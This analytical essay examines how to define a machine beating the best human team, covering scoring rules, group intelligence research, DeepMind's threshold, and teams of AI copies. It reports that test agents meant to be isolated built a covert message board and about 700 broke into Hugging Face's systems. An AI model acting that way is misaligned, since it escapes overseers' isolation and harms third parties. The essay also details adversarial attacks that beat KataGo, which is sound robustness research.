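Tasks with an opponent still count. A fraudster who keeps changing a loan application until a bank's AI approves it has found a weakness in that AI, but detecting fraud is an ordinary intellectual task. The bank would be right to prefer human staff if the same application would not have fooled them.

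### The repaired definition

With these changes, we can state exactly what it means to do at least as well as the best human team everywhere and better wherever there is room. For each task t, let M(t) be the machine's expected score and H(t) the best team's. Let C(t) be the highest expected score that anyone could reach with the same information, tools and time. The claim then has two parts:

- M(t) ≥ H(t) for every task t.
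- M(t) > H(t) for every task t on which H(t) is below C(t).

The table applies this to four tasks. The 700 in the last row is an invented figure.

| Task | Best team | Best possible | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses against a perfect player | a draw | a draw | a draw |
| Calling 100 fair coin tosses | 50 right | 50 right | 50 right |
| Writing a perfect halting checker | failure | failure | nothing, since failure is a tie |
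| Deciding in a month which of 1,000 programs stop | 700 right | unknown, at most 1,000 | at least 700, and more if more is possible |

The last row is still difficult to interpret, because if the machine also gets 700 right, we can't tell whether it has failed to improve on the team or whether 700 is the most anyone could manage in a month. The first part of the definition is easier to test, because one task on which the team does better is enough to show that the machine doesn't meet it.

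The definition also assumes each task has a score. If a team's wedding speech is funnier and the machine's is more moving, neither is better overall until someone decides how much each quality counts. We could make "write the funniest speech" and "write the most moving speech" separate tasks, but then the machine would have to at least match the team on both.

### "Every" and "virtually all"

The weaker phrase "virtually all" allows exceptions, but counting them requires a list of tasks, and there is no natural list. "Multiply by 7" and "multiply by 8" could be two tasks or parts of one, and if we split arithmetic finely enough, any calculator would outperform people at 99% of the tasks listed. "Virtually all" therefore has a clear meaning only when someone specifies which tasks count and how much weight each has.

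A few exceptions can also affect many projects. Suppose a machine beats the team at 99% of tasks and a typical project consists of 50 tasks. If the weak 1% is scattered at random, about 40% of projects will contain at least one task that the team does better, since 0.99^50 is roughly 0.6. The machine might still do better on the whole project if it does the other tasks well enough, but good drawings will not make up for a worse check of whether a bridge design is safe.

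One practical advantage of the weaker wording is that testing can support it. If a machine won on 300 tasks drawn at random from an agreed list, we could be about 95% confident that it would lose or tie on no more than 1% of the list. No number of wins on sampled tasks could establish that it would win on every task, because it might still lose or tie on one that wasn't tested.

### Better on average, worse on one task

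Suppose a team scores 80 out of 100 on each of ten tasks. A machine scores 95 on nine of them and 20 on the tenth. Its average is 87.5, which is 7.5 points higher than the team's, but it does not outperform the team at every task because it scores lower on the tenth.

Other ways of combining scores penalize uneven ability more. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes superintelligence as being better than humans at any task and rates systems with a geometric mean of ten abilities. With equal weights, this means multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. The machine in the example would get 81.3 and still narrowly beat the team's 80. If its weakest score were 10 instead of 20, it would get 75.8 and lose. Chojecki also sets minimum scores for particular abilities, which catch weaknesses that an average would hide.

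A machine whose lowest score is higher than a team's lowest score can still lose to the team on some tasks. If the machine scores 85 on all ten tasks, and the team scores 80 on nine and 90 on the tenth, the team wins the tenth. To check whether the machine outperforms the team at every task, we have to compare their scores on each one.

The same problem arises within a single task. If a machine translates 10,000 contracts and does better than the team on 9,990, its average may be excellent even if the other ten translations are disastrous. The average is a reasonable measure when contracts arrive more or less at random, but a poor one if someone who profits from mistranslations can choose which contracts to send.

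### How amateurs' tricks beat a superhuman Go program

Go shows how large the difference between average and worst-case performance can be. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, the program also searches possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. Wang and colleagues estimated that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

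They then trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. The first version got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games this way. After the researchers added a rule about when KataGo may pass, this version of the adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

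The second version used a better trick. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and the adversary then captured the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, where one move takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

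The adversary was otherwise a terrible Go player. Human amateurs beat it, even though it could beat KataGo and KataGo could beat any professional. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring trick from the game records and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

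KataGo's developers had meanwhile begun starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | KataGo or other program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
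|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a modified KataGo | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | a new program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new trick that didn't involve a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then kept KataGo from capturing back. The other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that another ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, so more search helped KataGo.

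The nine rounds of attack and defence helped too. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, although the one from the last round of training still won 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that it and its opponent both misjudge.

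People still lose to the best programs in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes careful territorial play in the deciding game and quotes him as unsure that he could win consistently even with the handicap. The match is therefore evidence of KataGo's usual strength, not of its resistance to the ring trick. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it seems to be an open question whether a newly trained adversary could still beat the networks of 2026.

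These results can fairly be held against KataGo, even though the adversaries practised on a frozen opponent, because people can learn from a defeat before the next game. Tseng and colleagues say that even a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring. Nobody has trained a program on millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such a program might find weaknesses there as well.

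Excluding tasks that refer to the contestants doesn't help KataGo either, because the adversary is a fixed program, and "beat this program at Go" refers to neither KataGo nor any human. Amateurs can do this task, and the KataGo of 2022 almost always failed at it. A machine that outperforms the best human team at every task can still lose to some opponents, but those opponents must do at least as well against the best human team. KataGo didn't meet this condition at Go, the game it was built for, despite its enormous advantage on average.

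### Epistemic efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed another way to compare a machine with people. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The agent may still be wrong. No superintelligence would know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you learned its estimate, your own best estimate, given everything you know, should then be the same.

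This is epistemic efficiency, which concerns beliefs. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose. Arbital considers an agent almost surely superintelligent if it is efficient in both ways, in every domain, relative to all of humanity. Humanity here includes human institutions, so no company or research field could have a more accurate model of the world than the agent can learn.

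The main analogy is with share prices. Large companies' shares are often mispriced, as later crashes show, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month from public information. Companies themselves are not efficient in this sense. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping him was a mistake.

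Efficiency works well for several of the troublesome tasks. On a coin toss, the machine gives a probability of 50% and nobody can improve on it. It doesn't have to decide every case of the halting problem, as long as people can't predict which way its guesses are wrong. It doesn't have to give anyone else's testimony, because efficiency concerns only its own beliefs and choices. Private knowledge is still a problem. If you have written the number 83 on a piece of paper and the machine's estimate is 50, you know the estimate is too low. So the comparison again requires both sides to have the same information.

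Tasks designed to make the machine fail are harder to judge. Suppose the machine is asked for the probability that the number it is about to give will be below 50%. An answer of 30% makes the event certain, so it is too low, while an answer of 70% makes the event impossible, so it is too high. Anyone can predict that the machine will be wrong, but nobody could suggest a better policy than giving some wrong answer. This is therefore arguably not a "real" error, and the machine can still be instrumentally efficient. Efficiency is a fairer measure here than a direct contest with a team, which would count the wrong answer as a loss for the machine.

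It doesn't make the demand for worst-case performance easier to meet. A person who knew the ring trick could look at a position where KataGo put its chance of winning at 99% and correctly expect it to lose. An amateur can predict this systematic error, so KataGo was not epistemically efficient even relative to amateurs.

Arbital warns that modern chess programs are not efficient relative to all people. But it says an ordinary person should treat one as efficient relative to himself, because it won't make any mistake he can recognise. The same advice about Go would have been wrong for anyone who had seen the trick. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result may not carry over to chess.

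A comment below the Arbital article argues that a superintelligence would have to be efficient at everything. It assumes that an AI corrects every bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence predicts its own remaining errors better than people do. If people could predict an error, the AI could predict it too and would already have corrected it. The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Predicting one's own errors is an intellectual task, and being far better than people at something does not guarantee being better at predicting one's errors in it, since KataGo was much worse at this in ring positions than people who had studied the trick.

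Another commenter objects that very little depends on reaching full efficiency. The economic value of AI systems and the problem of making them safe don't change in kind when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way, and a machine with a few predictable weaknesses could be enormously useful or dangerous. The commenter grants that full efficiency does affect how hard it is for people to contribute anything useful. If a team can still predict some of the machine's errors, the team and the machine together can do better than the machine alone.

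## The best human team as the standard

A machine that can beat every expert one at a time may still lose to several of them working together. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large collectives of experts. They define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". Under this definition, a team can never do worse than its best member, because that member's work alone can count as the team's result. Real teams sometimes do worse than their best member because they don't know which member to listen to.

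### What a team gains

Suppose 25 engineers each estimate how many weeks a project will take, and each is typically wrong by 10 weeks. If they average their estimates, some of the errors cancel. The remaining error depends on how similar their mistakes are:

variance of the average = s²((1 − c)/n + c)

- s is the typical error of one member (the standard deviation).
- n is the number of members.
- c is the correlation between any two members' errors. It is 0 if one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make the same mistake.

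The formula assumes that every member has the same s and every pair has the same c. It follows from the rule that the variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances, each s², plus n(n − 1) covariances, each c × s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that variance is the team's typical error.

With c = 0, the variance is 100/25 = 4, so the typical error falls from 10 weeks to 2. With c = 0.2, the variance is 100 × (0.032 + 0.2) = 23.2, and the typical error is still about 4.8 weeks. A larger team would hardly help, because even a million engineers with c = 0.2 would typically be wrong by 4.5 weeks. Averaging doesn't remove the error they share, which may come from reading the same optimistic brief.

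This affects who should be on the team. If 25 better engineers are each typically wrong by 8 weeks, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically wrong by 5.8 weeks, which is worse than the average of the weaker but more varied team. A single outstanding engineer who is typically wrong by 4 weeks would beat both teams, so a group's average is not necessarily a harder standard than its best member.

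Groups can also catch mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment in which Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups did much better, mostly because they found a solution more often. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them.

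Some of this advantage is simple arithmetic. If each of four people has an independent 20% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of them will solve it 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and the others only have to recognise the right answer. If one member can solve every such puzzle and the other three can solve none, the group is only as good as that member. The group beats its average member in both cases, so an experiment that makes only that comparison can't show whether groups beat their best member.

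The other results in the survey mostly favour groups. In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them. In a 1952 study of the game of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

The third advantage is division of labour, which can put a team far ahead of its best member. A hospital's staff can treat more kinds of illness than any one doctor could learn to treat. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and when there is a deadline, that extra capacity can decide whether a task succeeds. A machine with expert skill in every speciality would not need colleagues for their knowledge, but it might need many instances to finish on time.

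### What a team loses

In a team of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to talk to each other. Five people form 10 pairs, 10 people form 45, and 50 people form 1,225. If every pair needs ten minutes a week, each member of the team of five spends 40 minutes a week on these conversations, while each member of the team of 50 spends more than eight hours.

Large organisations avoid most of these conversations by using a hierarchy. With one director, seven managers and six engineers under each manager, 50 people need only 49 links. But a message between engineers in different groups passes through four handoffs. If each handoff loses a tenth of what matters, about 66% arrives. So a team that doubles in size may get less than twice as much done, and past some point adding people makes the result worse.

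### Collective intelligence

If some groups are good at nearly everything, we could find the best human team by testing groups on a few tasks and picking the winner. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reported that such groups exist. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single number, the general factor or g. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups and called it c (unrelated to the correlation c above).

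In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor, called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next largest for 18%. A group's c score predicted how well it played checkers (a correlation of 0.52), but neither the average intelligence of its members nor that of its most intelligent member was a significant predictor. A second study with 152 groups of two to five gave a similar result. Its final task was an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted how well people did on this task when they worked alone, but did not significantly predict how well groups did.

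Groups had higher c scores if their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. If c is real, a team of the cleverest people available may be far from the best team.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) then examined 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had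 failed partly or completely.

In the samples that measured it, c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later group tasks, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06, but that figure came from just five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of group, had found a correlation of 0.28. About 80% of the studies in the 2021 review were too small to detect the correlations reliably.

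The critics don't agree on what should replace c. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. They also cite a study in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and a review that found a single factor only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, Barlow attributes group performance mainly to what the task requires and how members communicate.

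Woolley's own position has also become more complicated. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 1,356 groups and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors (memory, attention and reasoning).

It is therefore uncertain whether one team could be the best at most things. To compare with a machine, it seems safer to choose a separate team for each task, based on how well its members have worked together before. The evidence is also limited to small groups that worked together for a few hours, often strangers in a laboratory, so we can infer little from it about a chip-design team of several hundred engineers.

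### A coder, a writer and a machine

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from Google DeepMind, show how a machine can beat every person and still lose to a pair. In their example, a product needs both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The competence of a worker or a team is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

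competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does the writer. Together, their average skills are 5 and 5, so their competence is 5. An AI with a skill of 4 at both tasks has a competence of 4, which is more than twice either person's but lower than the pair's. Adding identical copies of the AI would not raise its competence, because their average skills would still be 4 and 4. Imas and colleagues call the pair's advantage "mosaic intelligence".

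The result depends on the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. That suits a product that is useless without a manual. If good code could make up for bad writing, an ordinary average might be better. The coder alone would then have a competence of 5, the writer would add nothing, and the AI would score lower than either of them alone.

The example also shows that beating the best team at a project is a different standard from beating the best person at every task. An AI with a skill of 6 at both tasks would beat the pair at the whole product, 6 to 5, but lose to the coder at coding, 9 to 6.

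Competence is only half of the model. Each worker also has a coordination score, which determines how well a team copes with growth. For a team of m workers whose average coordination is k, the output of each worker is

competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in small teams and then levels off. The last factor is the loss from working with more colleagues if k is below 1. Imas and colleagues argue that human teams have this loss because people have limited attention, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to look after.

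Output per worker is highest when the team has 1.75/(1 − k) − 1 members, where k is the coordination score. The coder and the writer have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best team size is 6. Two balanced teams of six produce 165.3 units in total, while one team of twelve produces 158.9. Better coordination increases the best team size, but higher competence only makes each worker more productive.

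A third kind of worker, the coordinator, has a skill of 1 at both tasks and a coordination score of 0.97. She would rank last if people were tested one at a time. But when one coordinator joins each team of six, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0, and she earns more than three times what she could earn alone. This result fits Woolley's claim that individual test scores are a poor guide to a team's ability, but it isn't evidence for the claim because the effect is built into the model's assumptions.

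The AI with a skill of 4 can also overtake the human teams by coordinating better, without improving at either task. If a copy of the AI costs as much as a worker's time, AI-only teams become the cheaper producers once their coordination score passes about 0.852. Their best size is then nearly 11 copies. A benchmark that tested one copy on coding and writing would show no change.

Imas and colleagues use the two kinds of ability to distinguish four regimes. The figures below come from their example, in which the average person has a competence of 1.69 and a coordination score of 0.78.

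| Regime | AI's skill at both tasks | AI's coordination | AI-only firms in a very large market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 to 9 | 0.78 to just under 1 | many firms of limited size |
| Supercompetent AI | above 9 | 1 or lower | many firms of limited size |
| Supercooperative AI | 9 or lower | above 1 | one giant firm |
| ASI | above 9 | above 1 | one giant firm |

When a team's coordination score is above 1, adding colleagues no longer has a downside, so each worker's output keeps rising as the team grows. Imas and colleagues stress that this result comes from a simplified model, and that regulation, competition and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm from forming in practice. They judge that AI teams in 2026 still score well below 1.

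Even in the example's ASI regime, all six coders and all six writers keep their jobs in a small market. The AI is better than them at both tasks, but its computing power costs money, and they accept wages low enough to compete. People can therefore stay employed after a machine has outperformed them, though the example covers only the case just past the threshold.

In this model, a machine that is better than the best individual at every skill, and coordinates at least as well, also beats every team, because a team's average skill can't be higher than its best member's. The team standard would then be barely harder to meet than the individual one. But the model leaves out how 25 people with different blind spots can correct one another's errors. Twenty-five copies of one machine may share most of their blind spots, and if they do, a human team could have an advantage that a list of its members'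 skills wouldn't show.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in more detail than most. The machine should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also take less time, perhaps a tenth as long or less. With 30,000 experts, the machine would have to outdo 300,000 person-years of work in about a year or less.

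Genewein and colleagues chose a past date because people improve when their tools do. A team with today's software can do things the same team could not have done in 2010, so without a fixed date, a standard based on the best human team would keep rising. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues consider this clearly against the spirit of the definition, and they say ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for the experts to do it.

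The fixed date also rules out AlphaFold, which didn't exist in 2010. But a machine could then predict protein structures better than 30,000 biologists with 2010 computers and still do worse than three biologists with a laptop today. Passing the threshold would show that the machine surpasses human teams using 2010 tools, but it wouldn't settle whether present-day teams could still compete.

Nobody can run the test directly. No one has ever assigned tens of thousands of leading experts to one problem for a decade, and real groups of that size are not well coordinated. Anyone judging whether a machine has passed would have to compare it with smaller teams, or with what a whole research field has achieved on its own.

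Genewein and colleagues also describe an alternative "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Suppose a team scores 80 at a task, a machine scores 90, and the two together score 95. The machine outperforms the team but fails the obsolescence test, because working with people still raises its score by 5 points.

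The second definition is usually more demanding. If a team could still beat the machine at some task, the same team with access to the machine could do at least as well by ignoring it, provided they knew when to do so, and people would still be adding something. The definition also doesn't require a cut-off date, because people can use the best tool available, which is the machine itself.

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless prefer the first definition. They think obsolescence may set a much higher bar, because people working with a powerful AI could remain useful long after they stop being competitive on their own. They also warn against taking the name literally, because even if people could add nothing to the machine's thinking, they would still be needed to use it to produce things they find worthwhile.

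### Are companies already superintelligent?

A large company can design an aircraft or audit a bank, which no individual can do. AI Impacts treats organisations as historical examples of "intelligences that routinely outperform individual humans", and suggests studying how people have tried to control them. It adds that the comparison with AI is limited, because people can't separate their minds from their bodies the way an AI's operator can separate software from hardware, and can't be divided into modules and rearranged.

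Bostrom objects that companies do worse than a single brain in many fields, and AI Impacts notes that people call a text "written by a committee" as an insult. The objection is weaker than it looks if a company can give each job to the right employee. For example, a firm can't hold a conversation as a committee, but it can send its best talker. It will still fail if nobody in the firm knows who the best person is, or if it chooses someone else because of office politics.

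Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency gives another reason to exclude companies, since outsiders can often see a company's mistakes. An anonymous comment below the AI Impacts article adds that if a company were efficient, we could get the best nuclear power plant design anyone could imagine by paying the company under a well-written contract, but nobody expects this to work. A reply points out that efficiency is relative, so an institution may be efficient compared with some people or groups but not others.

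Whether a company counts as superintelligent depends on whether it is compared with one person or with the best human team. A large company outperforms any individual at many tasks, though probably not at virtually all of them. It can't outperform the best human team at anything, because it is a human team. A machine that outperforms the best human teams would therefore have to outperform companies too, including at tasks no individual can do.

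### Two matches against a team

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World". More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had about a day to vote on each move, and the World played the one with the most votes. Four young players, including the 15-year-old Irina Krush, published recommendations. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won after 62 moves.

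On their own, most of the voters would have lost to Kasparov quickly, so the advisers, the discussion and the vote clearly helped. But a vote is a poor way to carry out a plan. If 40% of voters choose an attacking move, 35% choose one defensive move and 25% choose another, the attacking move wins even though most voters wanted to defend. On the next turn, the defenders may agree on a move that makes the attack pointless. Much of the discussion also took place on public message boards, where Kasparov could read it.

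A team of five grandmasters, with a captain, private discussions and the same four months, might have done much better than the 50,000 voters, so the game doesn't show that one great player is better than the best team. If a machine had won the same game, it would have shown only that the machine could beat a large crowd that chose its moves by vote.

In May 2017, AlphaGo played one game against five leading Chinese professionals, who sat together and discussed each move. The team had two and a half hours of thinking time and resigned after 254 moves. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, lost all three of his own games to AlphaGo that week but was not on the team.

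This group was much more skilled than the crowd of 1999 and could discuss its ideas before each move. But it had little time for discussion, and the five players had studied the same style of Go, so they probably shared many misjudgments. The game is good evidence that five professionals at one board could not beat AlphaGo in an afternoon, but weaker evidence about a team with months to prepare, a computer and a copy of the program to practise against.

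The researchers who found the ring trick had most of these advantages when they attacked KataGo. Their attack shows how much the result of a contest between people and a Go program can depend on what the people are allowed to use. It doesn't prove that the five professionals could have beaten AlphaGo with the same resources, because KataGo is a different program.

### What a fair comparison has to state

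Time limits should specify both the length of the contest and the total hours of work. Twenty people working 40 hours a week for ten weeks put in 8,000 hours. So does a machine running 1,000 instances for eight hours, but it finishes the same day. Finishing early may matter more than anything else in containing an epidemic, but hardly at all in proving a theorem. A team may also need time to work together beforehand, since one study in the AI Impacts survey found that groups whose members had done so were better at detecting lies than newly formed ones.

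The winner can depend on the budget. At $100 an hour, the 8,000 hours of human work cost $800,000. If the machine loses after using $5,000 of computing power, we don't know whether it would have lost with $800,000. A machine may also beat a team on a small budget but gain little from more money, while the team continues to improve. A claim about the best result at any price and a claim about the best result for $10,000 therefore need separate tests.

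The rules should specify whether the team may use ordinary software, specialised AI such as AlphaFold, other general AI systems, or the machine it is competing against. A ban on all software would make the machine look better than it is, since hardly any engineer works without software. If the team may use the machine itself, the contest tests whether people can still improve on what the machine does alone.

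Selection is the easiest condition to get wrong. "The best team" should mean the best for the task, so a team of mathematicians should not have to represent humanity at translation. The organisers also need to choose the team before they see the results. Suppose 100 equally good teams attempt a task, with an average score of 70 and a typical variation of 5 points due to luck. The highest score will be about 82 or 83, although every team's true level is 70. A machine that scores 78 on its only attempt would lose to the luckiest team but would probably beat that team in a rematch. A company would inflate its machine's score in the same way if it ran the machine 100 times and published only the best attempt.

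With these conditions included, "The machine beats the best human team at finding security flaws" might become: "In 30 days, with a budget of $500,000 each, the machine found more serious flaws in the same 50 programs than a team of 12 specialists did. The specialists, whom an independent panel chose in advance for their record as a team, could use any tool on sale except the machine." Someone could still object that 12 was the wrong number or that another team would have done better, and could organise a second contest to find out.

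## Many copies of one system working as a team

A machine intelligence can also work as a team. An operator who can pay for 1,000 instances of a model can give each one part of the job without having to recruit them. A system that loses to 12 specialists when it runs as one copy might therefore beat them when it runs as 1,000, depending on how well the copies work together and how similar their mistakes are.

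### What copying makes possible

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power.

| Advantage | What happens today | What may come later |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models take in several books in seconds | Fast control of many sensors and machines |
| Processing speed | More computing power buys longer reasoning or more parallel attempts | Much faster thinking, even with diminishing returns |
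| Memory | Models have memorized large parts of the internet | Working memory far larger than a person's |
| Independence from hardware | Operators run the same model on many computers | A system that moves to new hardware while running |
| Exact copying | Operators start, stop and duplicate instances | Copies of systems with years of experience |
| Sharing of experience | Computers pool what they learn during training | Instances that keep learning on the job and share the results |

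Genewein and colleagues cite current models as evidence for fast reading and memorization. The other entries in the middle column are ordinary practice at AI companies, and the entries in the right column are expectations.

Copying can avoid a lot of repeated preparation. Suppose an instance spends three days working out how a bank's software fits together. The operator can save its state and start 50 instances from that point, whereas a bank that hired 50 engineers would have to teach each of them. The operator can also pause all 50 instances while the bank makes a decision, then resume them with no loss of information.

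Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient algorithms together multiply the useful amount of computing by about 10 each year. If that continued for a decade, someone could run 10 billion copies of a system for every one that runs today, which is more than one per living person. They describe this as hypothetical and give reasons why the growth may slow.

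Sharing what the copies learn is harder than sharing files. During training, many computers each process part of the data and then average their adjustments to the parameters. But a copy at work normally has fixed parameters, so it can pass on only what it has written down. A LessWrong essay, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, claims that operators can apply any fine-tune (a round of extra training) to every copy. One commenter doubts that separate fine-tunes can be combined, because extra training on one task slightly worsens performance on others. A million separately trained copies therefore probably couldn't be merged into one model of the same size with all their skills. Genewein and colleagues add that recordings of another agent's actions may not contain enough information to learn from. For example, a video of a surgeon who stops halfway through an operation may not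 show why she stopped.

### Copies make similar mistakes

Averaging helped the 25 engineers who estimated the length of a project because many of their errors cancelled. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so more of their errors are likely to point the same way. If each copy is typically wrong by 10 weeks and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average of 25 copies is typically wrong by

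√(100 × (0.2/25 + 0.8)) ≈ 9.0 weeks

A million copies would only reduce this to 8.9 weeks. The 0.8 correlation is assumed for illustration. The engineers, with a correlation of 0.2, had an error of 4.8 weeks, so 25 copies would beat them only if each copy's own error were less than about 5.4 weeks.

The correlation is below 1 because models pick their words partly at random and the operator can give each copy different instructions and documents. But a gap in training affects every copy. If 25 copies of KataGo had voted on a move in one of the ring positions it misjudged, they would probably all have rated the position as won.

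Letting the copies talk to each other doesn't always help. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents improvised a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages based on shared false beliefs about how the test was scored. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated well enough to carry out an attack, but even with so many of them in contact, they didn't correct their false beliefs.

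Similar errors do less harm if someone can check the answers, because then one success is enough, but they still limit what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems on its first try. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 20% chance of success, ten copies would solve 89% of the set. But if the model had a 40% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, ten copies would solve just under 50%, and ten thousand would do hardly any better.

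### Teams that people organized

In many early systems, people wrote instructions that gave each copy a role, such as planning, writing code or testing it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) described many such setups as "based on fancy prompts" and predicted that this approach would not last.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates of 41% to 87% for these teams across several kinds of work, according to Imas and colleagues. Imas and colleagues attribute these failures to agents working at cross purposes, information lost in handovers between agents, and faulty checking. The failure rates alone don't show that teamwork was the problem, since a single agent might have failed at the same tasks.

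Kim and colleagues found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on sequential planning, where each step depends on the one before. A second agent can't do much on such a task until the first has finished, and information can be lost in the handoff. They also found that groups without coordination amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. If one agent misreads a budget as $50,000 instead of $500,000 and five others build on that figure without checking it, all five parts of the plan will be wrong.

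Discussion among agents has limits as well. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy rose with up to four agents and fell with more. Two rounds of debate gave the best results. Further rounds made pairs of agents less accurate and had no noticeable effect on larger groups. The study also tested an arrangement in which several models propose answers and later layers of models combine them. Adding proposers and adding layers both helped, so the four-agent limit applies to debate on this test and not to team size in general.

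### More copies or longer thinking

A team of ten agents usually uses about ten times as much computing power as one agent, so it may do better for that reason alone. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares using a fixed computing budget for one stronger agent with dividing it among many weaker ones. It assumes that each agent gains less from each additional unit of computing power.

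For example, suppose an agent's estimate is typically wrong by 10 weeks with one unit of computing power and by 7 weeks with four units. If four one-unit agents made independent errors, the average of their estimates would typically be wrong by 5 weeks, so splitting the computing power would be better. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would be wrong by 9.2 weeks, and the single four-unit agent would be clearly more accurate. The two choices are equally good at a correlation of 0.32.

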